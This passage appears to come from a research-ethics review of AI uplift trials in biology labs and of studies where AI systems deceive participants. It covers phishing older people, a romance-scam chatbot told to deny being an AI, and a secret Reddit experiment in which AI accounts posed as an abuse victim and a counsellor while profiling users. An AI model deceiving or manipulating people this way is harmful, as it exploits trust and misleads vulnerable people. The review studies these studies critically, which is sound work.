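Hong and colleagues designed the tasks to be "chemically and biologically discontinuous". The researchers supplied separate plasmids for making a virus, so volunteers didn't use the ones they built in the cloning task. The RNA that volunteers measured was also unrelated to the virus. No volunteer therefore carried a virus through every stage from genetic sequence to finished product.

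The tasks were not fully separated. Only volunteers who had kept their cells alive could attempt virus production, which used the same type of human cells as the cell culture task.

Someone who had carried a harmless virus through the whole process might be able to repeat it with a dangerous one. Using harmless materials doesn't reduce this risk, but separating the tasks does, because participants would still have to work out how to fit the steps together. Separation also means that no notebook or chat log should contain a tested procedure for the whole process.

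It is hard to say how much protection separating the steps gives, since the trial didn't test whether volunteers could connect them afterwards. An AI system might help them do so, and a trained biologist would probably need no help. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, separation offers the least protection against the simplest attacks, because volunteers still practise those skills. In this trial, 95 people learned to maintain human cells, although they could have learned this on a university course.

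Separating the tasks also made the trial less realistic. Volunteers didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or use the product of one task in the next, so a real attempt would probably fail more often. The main outcome counts people who passed three largely separate tests, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* overstates the result by calling it a measure of end-to-end success.

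The loss of realism seems worth accepting. The trial could still compare the two arms on each skill, and it mainly lost evidence on whether AI helps people connect the steps. As with written plans, researchers could study that separately with a harmless project.

### Safety training

Volunteers completed safety training online and in person before they started, and the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't complete it or refused to follow the laboratory's rules. Active Site adds that trained safety officers supervised the volunteers continuously. The training should prevent many accidents caused by ignorance of basic precautions, and the supervision gives the officers a chance to stop others.

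During training, volunteers received only safety instruction on the equipment, because explaining it further would have helped them with the tasks. But the line between technical and safety advice is often unclear. For example, balancing a centrifuge is part of using it properly, but it is also a safety matter because an unbalanced centrifuge can break apart and injure someone.

It would be better to teach participants in both arms how to operate any machine that can cause injury. This would make the tasks slightly easier but would hardly reduce the trial's realism, because a wrongdoer who bought a centrifuge could read its manual.

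### Consent and pseudonyms

All the volunteers gave written consent. The recruitment and consent materials stated that volunteers could decline or withdraw without penalty and would still be paid for time already spent. This protects people who would otherwise stay in a study because they can't afford to lose the money they have earned, although volunteers who completed the trial also received a bonus.

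Hong and colleagues don't report what the consent form said about the trial's purpose or about the possibility of wrong AI advice. Some people might not want to practise the steps of building a virus, even a harmless one, if they knew that the researchers were studying misuse. Volunteers in the AI arm also need to know that the system may give confident but wrong advice about something hazardous, because people easily assume that a tool supplied by a laboratory is safe to rely on there.

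Each volunteer submitted samples under a secret identification code and used a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for other study activities. This was mainly meant to keep the people assessing samples from knowing which arm each sample came from. The pseudonyms also gave volunteers some privacy, but they couldn't hide anyone's identity from people in the same room for eight weeks, and a name in a notebook or a personal remark to a chatbot could reveal who wrote it.

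Researchers at SecureBio and RAND have since reused the trial's records, going through volunteers' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where the work had gone wrong (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). This was valuable because more was learned from the trial without exposing anyone to further physical risk. Volunteers should be told about such reuse before they consent. The consent form could ask them to agree to later analysis by outside researchers, and the trial's staff could remove personal details before sharing the records.

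### The three groups of reviewers

Advarra, a commercial IRB, approved the protocol and every amendment. The Common Rule probably didn't require this review, because the listed funders were the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, none of which is a federal agency. The review gave people outside Active Site the authority to reject a plan that treated volunteers badly, but misuse of the results was probably outside its scope.

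Active Site says that a biosafety committee also approved the protocol. Its review covered the biological hazards but probably not the chat logs. The review may have been legally required, because Cambridge has had its own ordinance on recombinant DNA since the 1970s, and it also applies to private laboratories.

The paper's methods section mentions neither the biosafety committee's approval nor the safety officers. The acknowledgements thank the committee and name two of its members but don't describe what they reviewed. These protections are important enough to describe in the main account of the trial, where other researchers would look for a model to copy.

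An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security addressed some of the remaining risks. It advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication, which gave it a chance to stop the release of dangerous details.

Two of the board's ten named members represented funders. One came from Sentinel Bio and the other from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies that made the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation, but this doesn't cover publication, which the board could authorise. The companies had an interest in a finding that their models gave novices little help.

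There is no sign that the funders influenced the result. Active Site registered the main outcome before the trial began, and its statistical plan before anyone on the analysis team knew which volunteers were in which arm. Registering these made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit a sponsor, but it couldn't stop a board from delaying or blocking an unwelcome paper. Future trials could let funders comment on dangerous details but leave the vote on publication to board members without a financial interest.

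### The missing record of accidents

Hong and colleagues don't say, in the main paper or its appendices, whether any injuries, spills or other adverse events occurred. The omission is surprising because they say the study meets CONSORT 2025, a reporting guideline for randomised trials whose checklist includes the harms in each group. They did record how frustrated and mentally taxed the volunteers felt during each task.

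The lack of reporting on harms doesn't show whether a serious accident occurred. The most likely explanation may be that the researchers associated reporting harms with drug trials and considered laboratory accidents a matter for the safety staff.

A count of injuries would have been useful even if it was zero. The volunteers attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 5,700 in total. If nobody was hurt, one could be 95% confident that the injury rate was below about one in 1,900 sessions. At the rate of one injury per 2,000 sessions in the invented laboratory case discussed earlier, a trial of this size would produce about three injuries. Committees reviewing similar trials currently have to guess the rate, although Active Site may well have figures that would improve the guess.

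Counting accidents separately in each arm would help show whether AI makes novices safer or less safe at the bench, which nobody yet knows. A volunteer might avoid an accident by asking the AI about a chemical before opening it, or cause one by trusting a wrong answer. Volunteers in the control arm could also follow bad advice from an old forum post. A randomised trial with the same safety rules in both arms is well suited to measuring the difference, and recording near misses as well as injuries would give researchers more events to compare.

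### Wrong advice at the bench

Hong and colleagues found that the AI models in the Active Site trial frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Volunteers with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control arm, but the two groups were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, a senior author of the paper, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

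The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues shows more clearly how often volunteers went ahead with the wrong fragments or method. In the cloning task, volunteers had to choose from 17 DNA fragments before assembling anything. Sixty people in the AI arm requested materials, and Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as requesting the correct ones, but many of these people had also requested incorrect fragments. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right fragments but the wrong assembly method.

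This left 29 people whose approach could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Those 12 were 21% of the 56 people in the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues infer that lack of manual skill was not the only barrier and that errors by the models may partly explain the low uplift.

The transcripts contained frequent incorrect advice, and many volunteers probably acted on it without noticing. The notebooks alone don't show that AI caused every wrong choice, since some volunteers may have misread good advice or not asked for any, and novices with only the internet also had trouble with cloning. Using the wrong DNA fragment only wastes time, but following a wrong instruction about heating a sealed container or disposing of a chemical could hurt someone, and a novice might be no better at spotting that kind of error.

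Between the second and eighth weeks, volunteers in the AI arm came to think that AI helped them less, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped. Scepticism that develops this slowly does little to protect volunteers in the first week, when they know least about the equipment.

Reading the chat logs is too slow to prevent accidents. Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, reflected on it in a piece published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. He treats finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation as a problem that future trials still have to solve. Software could flag messages about heat, pressure, waste or dangerous chemicals, but it would miss some, and volunteers might act before anyone read the alert.

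A better time to intervene is when a volunteer requests materials. Staff could compare the request with what the volunteer already has on the bench and refuse any dangerous combination. They would check only for safety, so a volunteer who asked for the wrong DNA would still get it. Hong and colleagues don't describe such a check.

Safety officers are still necessary, because even a hot plate or glass can cause an accident. In this trial they may have had many people to watch. Volunteers came in either the morning or the afternoon, and the arms worked in separate spaces. If equal numbers came to each session, each space held nearly forty people at a time. Active Site doesn't say how many officers it had.

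Officers also need to protect volunteers without coaching them. A warning such as "Stop, that tube isn't sealed" prevents a spill but also tells the volunteer that a step was wrong. Research staff can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which hazards justify stepping in, using the same wording in both arms and recording each intervention. Analysts could then check whether officers stepped in more often in one arm and whether that affected the result. If preventing an injury would compromise the data, the officer should still prevent it.

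### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller study with closer supervision. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none with experience of this kind of laboratory work, tried to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

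| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The results suggest uplift, but with five people in each group they are very weak evidence. Specialists also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study mainly as a way to learn how to run such trials, and their advice on safety is more useful than the success rates.

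They rank safety first among the requirements for a laboratory task, and say that the task must not use hazardous materials and that no probable mistake should be able to create one. In their example, a task is unsafe if it uses harmless substances that become hazardous when combined, even if the instructions never call for mixing them. This standard suits novices because it assumes that they will make mistakes. But it is hard to meet in a trial like Active Site's, where many more mistakes are possible because volunteers write their own protocols and choose from a large inventory.

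Romero-Severson and colleagues also conclude that researchers must observe volunteers directly, to keep them safe and to learn from what they do. Ideally, several observers would take notes independently and follow a clear rule for when to step in. Continuous oversight by safety officers at Active Site may have met the same need, but supervising a roomful of people is different from watching one person at a time. Watching 153 people that closely for eight weeks would be expensive. A reasonable compromise would be to watch each volunteer closely at first and whenever they use a new machine, and to rely on general supervision for tasks they have already done safely.

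Observation also revealed the kind of error that a trial needs to catch early. In preparatory work, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could process video and sound repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers called this the "red-button problem". The instruction only caused confusion because the button didn't exist, but if the equipment had had a red button with some other function, a volunteer might have pressed it. Switching to ChatGPT o1 seemed to solve the problem, although volunteers then complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

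Because people without AI completed the pilot's task fairly easily, Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose making it harder with time limits, incomplete reagents or mislabelled samples. Time limits and mislabelling fit poorly with the pilot's emphasis on safety. Time pressure encourages people to skip precautions. Mislabelling two tubes of harmless DNA could be acceptable, but volunteers must be able to trust the label on a chemical. If researchers plan to mislabel anything, the consent form should warn volunteers that some labels may be wrong and state which kinds of material will always be labelled correctly.

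They also suggest that AI systems could hinder misuse by refusing to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. This could make honest beginners less safe, because instructions for a machine often include how to avoid being hurt by it. It would also do little to stop someone who had the manual. Before adopting the idea, a developer would need to know whether people who got refusals looked up the correct procedure or guessed. A trial could test this with harmless equipment.

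Los Alamos's own review board approved the pilot. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal review even when the law doesn't require it, partly because it makes others see the research as more legitimate. Volunteers who already worked at the laboratory were probably used to strict safety rules, so their behaviour may not show how safely students would work.

### Newer models and trained scientists

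Both trials used AI systems that are now well out of date, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes found in the Active Site transcripts and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift, but their study did not put new volunteers in a laboratory, so it can't show how much more uplift there would be.

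Better models would change the risks of a trial. If they give fewer wrong instructions, they should cause fewer accidents, though volunteers may also become less careful about checking answers that are nearly always right. More people would complete the tasks and leave with useful skills and accurate notes. Nine people completed the core tasks in 2025. If half the volunteers could do so, keeping the tasks separate would matter more. A committee therefore shouldn't approve a repeat of the trial merely because the first one seemed safe.

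The reanalysis also suggests a way to use fewer volunteers. Choosing DNA fragments is done on a computer, so researchers can put the volunteers' original questions to each new model and see whether the answers have improved. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose running a few large laboratory trials, identifying exactly where AI helps, and turning those points into tests that need no volunteers. Under the necessity argument, later laboratory trials should concentrate on what such tests can't measure. More than half of the 29 volunteers with a workable approach to cloning still failed, and only a laboratory trial can show whether a better model would have helped them.

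In a proposal published by METR, Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. This schedule would keep the evidence reasonably current, but it could expose roughly 300 novices a year to laboratory hazards if each trial were as large as Active Site's.

Righetti also wants researchers to start developing trials with teams of experts, for example to study whether AI helps them design new biological or chemical weapons. He expects these trials to be harder to run and to need more responsible oversight. Trained scientists are less likely to hurt themselves in the lab and are better at recognising bad advice, but the danger to outsiders is greater. Experts can easily connect tasks that researchers have kept separate, and a successful design could be an information hazard even if nobody made the weapon.

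Existing safeguards are hard to apply to such work. The Los Alamos standard requires that no probable mistake could produce something hazardous, but with a new design, nobody may know in advance what a mistake, or even a success, would produce. Researchers could instead ask experts to improve a well-studied, harmless product, such as an industrial enzyme, and choose a property whose limits other scientists have already explored. That would be a much safer test of whether AI helps experts with design, although it would provide less evidence about whether AI helps them with weapons.

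## Studies in which the participants are the targets

In the trials described so far, volunteers play the wrongdoer, but in research on fraud and manipulation they are often the targets. An AI system tries to win them over by writing a scam email, keeping up a false friendship or arguing for a political position. These volunteers don't learn a dangerous skill, and they face almost no physical risk. But people behave differently when they know that someone is testing how easily they can be fooled, so researchers usually hide something from the volunteers, which weakens their informed consent.

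### AI as an assistant and AI acting alone

To measure uplift with scam emails, researchers would have some people write emails with an AI system and others write them without one, then compare how many recipients each group fooled. Most of the prominent studies instead compare an AI system acting alone with a person acting alone, which shows which is better at scamming but not how much the system would help a particular scammer.

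Such a comparison is still indirect evidence of uplift, because a fraudster who can leave a scam to an AI system benefits from all its skill. However, somebody has to set the system up. For their test of romance scams in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) built a program with separate parts for conversation, memory, typing delays and restarting lapsed chats, because an ordinary chatbot replies instantly and never writes first. A novice scammer might not be able to build such a program.

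One part of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a large study of persuasion, comes closer to measuring uplift. In the study, AI systems and people tried to change strangers' views on British policy. After losing to the AI, 43 elite competitive debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect on people's views rose by only 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. A propagandist would therefore probably gain much more in text conversations by having the AI write the messages than by learning from it.

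Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested emails that people and AI had produced together. According to MediaPost, Reuters reporters used chatbots to write several dozen phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into opening a harmful link, and picked the nine most likely to work. The test included no emails written by people alone, so it can't show whether the chatbots made the reporters better at phishing. Carrier Management (2025) reports that an earlier study led by Heiding compared ChatGPT's emails with human-written ones, with university students as the targets, and found them about equally effective.

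The fourth case is a University of Zurich experiment in which AI accounts secretly argued with members of a Reddit forum, r/changemyview.

| Study | Targets | What they agreed to | What they weren't told | What they learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers in California | "A behavioral study on emails" | That the emails were phishing tests | Those who clicked saw an explanation at once |
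| Gressel and colleagues | 22 adults, mostly from a university community | A week of chats, for a study of how people form relationships online | That one of their two partners was an AI system | The AI's identity, with the option to delete their data |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 adults recruited online | Text conversations in a paid study | Whether their partner was a person or an AI system | The main text describes no debriefing |
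| University of Zurich | Members of r/changemyview | Nothing | That an experiment was taking place | The forum's moderators told them about a month after hearing of it |

### What the three consented studies found

In the phishing test, 12 of the 108 volunteers (11%) clicked a link. With a sample this small, the true rate among similar people could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Heiding and Lermen call the 12 "compromised", a strong word for opening a harmless web page. The researchers took no money or bank details, and some people who open a phishing link become suspicious before they type anything in.

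In a study by Gressel and colleagues, 22 participants each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. One was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI system. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants and the human partners persuaded 18%, which would be 10 and 4 people. Participants also trusted the AI partner more (p = 0.007).

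The result is striking, but the study has several weaknesses. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some of the difference may be due to the apps. The human partners were not experienced scammers, and they did the chatting as part of their regular work. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left before the end and don't appear in the results.

Hackenburg and colleagues' work is much stronger statistically. In their last experiment, 2,888 people talked with an AI system, a professional fundraiser or an AI system that discussed a neutral topic. Each person could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Participants could lose at most £1, and only to a real charity, so the harm was very small. The same limit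 makes the experiment weak evidence about whether AI could persuade people to give up their savings.

### When researchers may mislead people

The three studies withheld different amounts of information from participants. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Heiding and Lermen described their study truthfully but very vaguely. Gressel and colleagues told participants that both partners were people and instructed the AI system to deny being an AI if anyone asked. Lying in reply to a direct question is harder to justify than silence, because the participant has shown by asking that the answer matters to her.

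Under the Common Rule, a review board can waive consent altogether, or approve a consent process that leaves out or changes some of the usual information. Five conditions apply:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information, researchers could not practicably use it in a form that doesn't identify people.
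4. The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
5. Where appropriate, participants receive further relevant information afterwards.

The second condition is easy to interpret too broadly. A study is not impracticable merely because many people would refuse to join it. If it were, researchers could most easily justify skipping consent for the studies that people object to most.

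Participants can also agree in advance to be misled, as the exemption for brief, harmless tasks requires. The researchers state in the consent form that they will hide or misstate something about the study's nature or purpose. Participants still don't know what that is, but they can decline to take part if they object to being misled.

Only the phishing test took place in the United States, so for the other three studies these conditions are a benchmark, not law. Swiss practice seems similar, though. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would check that a study without consent has low risk, that no other method would answer the question, and that the knowledge seems to justify the study. Researchers must also explain themselves to participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. For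 a study within a community, she would require permission from whoever is responsible for that community, such as a school's administration.

### Testing the consented studies

The phishing test meets most of the conditions. Older people with email accounts already receive phishing messages, and one to three more with harmless links add little risk. Explaining the study fully beforehand would have put everyone on guard. The debriefing is the weak point, because Heiding and Lermen describe an explanatory page for people who clicked but nothing for the 96 who didn't. One of the emails offered free coffee at a charity event, and someone who ignored the link might still have believed the event was real. The researchers could have debriefed everyone with one more email at the end.

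Gressel and colleagues' ethics board approved the deception on four grounds. The risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, where people can't be sure who they are talking to. Telling participants beforehand would have defeated the study's purpose, and no method without deception was feasible. Participants also got an immediate debriefing.

The second and third grounds seem sound. After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but it also suggests that there were clues and that many people would have noticed them if warned.

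The first ground is much weaker, because the everyday risk of messaging someone who fakes friendship from a script comes from the very crime under study. If a danger counted as minimal because criminals already expose people to it, researchers could justify imitating almost any common crime. The board should have asked whether a week of faked affection was likely to hurt anyone. One participant said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real", and another called the AI partner's company "almost addictive".

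Gressel and colleagues took the risk of distress seriously. They screened people for severe distress before enrolling them, set up alerts for worrying words, had staff read the chats twice a day and arranged referrals to counselling. They report no adverse events. But these precautions covered the week of chatting, and the most predictable distress would come later, when someone learns that a friend never existed. The ethics statement mentions no check on participants in the following weeks. It also doesn't say whether the ten people who left early were ever told the truth, or whether any participants learned that the human partner had also been following a scammer's plan.

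Hackenburg and colleagues needed much less deception. Participants consented, and an Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK government's AI Security Institute approved the research. Concealing the partner's identity was reasonable because the study was designed to compare the same conversation with a person and with an AI.

The larger problem is that participants may have left with false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points but was still 1.9. Some people probably still held an opinion partly because of a false claim they had encountered in the study.

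A good debriefing would correct these claims. The researchers already had an automated system that checked the persuaders' facts, so they could have sent each participant a list of the doubtful ones, after human checks on a sample. Many participants had several conversations, so the corrections would have to wait until after their last one. Correcting the claims would also spoil a later test of how long the effect lasts, but that loss seems acceptable because the test would mean leaving people misinformed for months.

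### The experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes their mind, they award it a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post replies and counted the deltas. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments. The AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters, according to Horizons.

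According to a post to members by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*), the AI's false identities included a male victim of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second AI system inferred people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts so that the replies could target them better. 404 Media reports in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the researchers falsely told this second system that the users had given informed consent.

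A university spokesperson told 404 Media that an ethics committee had called the planned study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The researchers told nobody beforehand and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The moderators add that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

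The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication, review how the study had gained approval, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review. But it also called the insights important and the risks minimal, and said suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The moderators told members in late April. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

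In their defence, the researchers said that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also argued that experiments with consent "lack ecological validity" (resemblance to real life), because people who have agreed to take part behave differently from people who don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them (The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025)).

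This argument has some merit. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and they acknowledge that such long exchanges are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. But the need for realism can't excuse inventing a history of sexual abuse, which it didn't require. The researchers read each comment before it was posted, so a person saw that story and approved it. The false identities also make the result harder to interpret. If a made-up victim changes someone's mind, the reason may be the lie rather than any special skill of the AI, and a human commenter who told the same lie might have done just as well.

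The experiment fails several of the Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent. Hurst thinks the study probably stopped being low-risk when the AI posed as a trauma therapist, because people don't normally share traumatic events in everyday life. She adds that, as a reviewer, she might not have foreseen that the AI would do this, which is a good reason to send any change of method back to the committee. The researchers disclosed the study to the moderators afterwards, but members heard about it only after a draft of the results existed, so they could not withdraw their data before the analysis.

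The condition on practicability is more debatable. The moderators say they would have refused permission, but that only shows that this forum was unavailable. They also note that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method is much safer, but it can't show whether a real person would change their mind. A reader commenting below Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) suggests a better compromise, based on the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing the secret. Researchers could ask a forum's members whether they would accept some undisclosed AI comments over the next year, and post only in reply to those who agreed.

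Even then, consent from the people who received the replies wouldn't cover the harm to the forum as a whole. Other members also read the exchanges, and they come because they expect to talk to people. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Hurst's requirement for permission from the community is meant to address this harm.

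Withholding the paper also meant that the public would learn less from an experiment whose risks members had already borne. The moderators thought that losing a paper was a reasonable penalty and that publication would encourage similar experiments. They were probably right about the encouragement. Fairly little knowledge was lost, because Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft online. The researchers mainly gave up peer review and academic credit.

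### Why warnings distort the result

If people expect a scam, they look for one. Suppose that, with no warning, 20% of people click on emails written with AI and 10% click on emails written without it. The uplift ratio U is 2 and the difference is 10 percentage points. A warning could change these figures in two ways:

| | Clicks with AI | Clicks without AI | U | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
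| No warning | 20% | 10% | 2 | 10 points |
| Warning halves all clicks | 10% | 5% | 2 | 5 points |
| Warning mainly exposes the clumsier emails | 10% | 2% | 5 | 8 points |

The warning always lowers the number of victims, so a study of warned people is a poor measure of how many would fall for the scam in real life. The warning's effect on the comparison is harder to predict. U is unchanged in the second row and more than doubles in the third.

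A warning may also mean exposing more people to the study. Researchers would need about 200 recipients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the first row, and about 430 in each group for the difference in the second.

Heiding and Lermen think their volunteers were more cautious than usual, because they knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days. But volunteers may also be more likely than usual to open a link, because they want to be helpful or assume that anything from the researchers is safe.

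Partial disclosure can avoid much of this. A consent form could say that the study will last three months, that participants will receive a few emails at unpredictable times, and that the researchers will not describe all of them truthfully. After several weeks, most people would probably be less alert. The form could ask people to treat all their emails as they normally would. It shouldn't promise that every odd message is harmless, because a participant might then mistake a real scam for part of the study. At the end, the researchers would tell participants clearly that the test messages have stopped.

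In conversation studies, researchers could tell all participants that their partner may be a person or an AI system. Everyone would then be equally suspicious, so the comparison between human and AI partners would remain reasonably fair, although participants might trust both less. The consent form should also mention upsetting subjects, so that someone who doesn't want to discuss sexual violence, for example, can avoid it without knowing who will raise it or why.

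### Older and lonely participants

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures cited by Heiding and Lermen. If researchers tested scams only on students, they would learn little about the older people who lose this money, and any protections based on the results might not suit them. Fair selection of participants is therefore a reason to include older people as well as to protect them. Age doesn't make someone unable to consent. The Common Rule requires additional safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, and its examples include people with impaired decision-making capacity, but not older people as such.

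Even a study of older volunteers can miss those most at risk. Heiding and Lermen recruited participants through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club, and the club's members probably know more about email than most people their age.

Romance scams make the problem worse, because scammers choose their victims. Former workers and managers from scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that scammers look for people who have money, are lonely and are eager for connection, and drop anyone who keeps expressing doubts. The volunteers in the seven-day test were mostly well-educated people from a university community. Gressel and colleagues argue that if an AI can deceive such people, it may be a greater threat to more vulnerable ones. That is plausible for the overall danger, but the AI's advantage over human scammers could be smaller with very lonely people, because they might trust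 either one.

Directly testing how these scams affect lonely people would mean giving them an attentive companion and then revealing that it was fake. They would probably become more attached than students with many friends, and lose more at the debriefing. Gressel and colleagues limited their study to a week partly to avoid such attachments. Recruiting lonely people for a longer version would be hard to defend, at least until researchers know how participants in the short version felt a month or two later. Researchers can interview past victims, as Gressel and colleagues did with five, to learn how the scams work without deceiving anyone again.

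Excluding older people from a study that only sends them a few test emails would protect them from very little. The main risk is shame, because someone who already worries about losing her independence may take clicking a link as proof that she is failing. Researchers should therefore debrief her in private, tell her how common such mistakes are, and give her the name of someone to call.

In the phishing test, a Reuters journalist helped recruit the volunteers and interview them afterwards. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. His story is useful to the public, but a person who has just learned that he was fooled is in a poor position to decide whether to talk to a reporter. It would be better to wait a few days and have someone from the research team first ask him whether he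 wants to be interviewed.

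## Harms to participants and how they are weighed

A volunteer who writes a scam message for a study knows that it is a study, so her risks differ from those of someone who receives a scam message. She may find the material upsetting or dislike what she learns about herself from the task. Her chat log could look terrible to an employer who doesn't know why she wrote it. She may also remember things she would rather not know, and she will have to spend time on the study.

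### Distress from the material

In December 2024, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), there was little empirical research on how red-teaming affects the people who do it. There is somewhat more now, but most of it concerns people who test AI systems or moderate content for a living.

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems. Some described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. On average, though, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a week on harmful content tended to report worse sleep (r = 0.36), as did those who worked in longer unbroken stretches (r = 0.43). These correlations don't show that the work caused the poor sleep, and only nine respondents did any red-teaming.

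*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a small experiment in which people from South Korea's regional universities tried to make an AI system repeat stereotypes about them. Their distress rose and their regard for their own group fell. Five participants (25%) reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

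How far these findings transfer depends on the task. Content moderators may see graphic images of violence and abuse, and according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, they sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift. Spending an afternoon reading about cell culture is very different work. The Active Site volunteers worked about 20 hours a week, more than the median of 15 hours that red teamers in the *AURA* survey spent on harmful content, but the volunteers were working with cells and DNA. Hong and colleagues found similar levels of frustration and effort in both arms, so using the AI system doesn't seem to have changed how much of a strain the work was.

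The research on red teamers applies better to tasks with a cruel purpose, such as planning an attack on a crowd or befriending a lonely widow to rob her. The Korean result is most relevant to volunteers with a personal connection to the harm. For example, a woman whose father lost his savings to a fraudster may find it much harder than others to write a scam, and general mental health screening could easily miss her. Researchers would do better to describe the themes beforehand and let people decline without giving a reason.

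Professional red teams already use some suitable safeguards. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, recommends giving testers mental health resources and ways to disengage when they need to. For *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems respond to people in crisis, only contributors who had opted into adversarial work took part in the most intensive sessions.

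People don't always use the support they are offered. Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional help, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. A ten-minute conversation at the end of every session would reach more volunteers than a phone number on the consent form.

Later distress is harder to detect. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators' well-being for 18 months. Active Site last followed up with its volunteers on the final day of laboratory work. A short questionnaire a month later would take little effort and would give boards reviewing the next trial evidence of how volunteers felt afterwards.

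### Unwelcome self-knowledge

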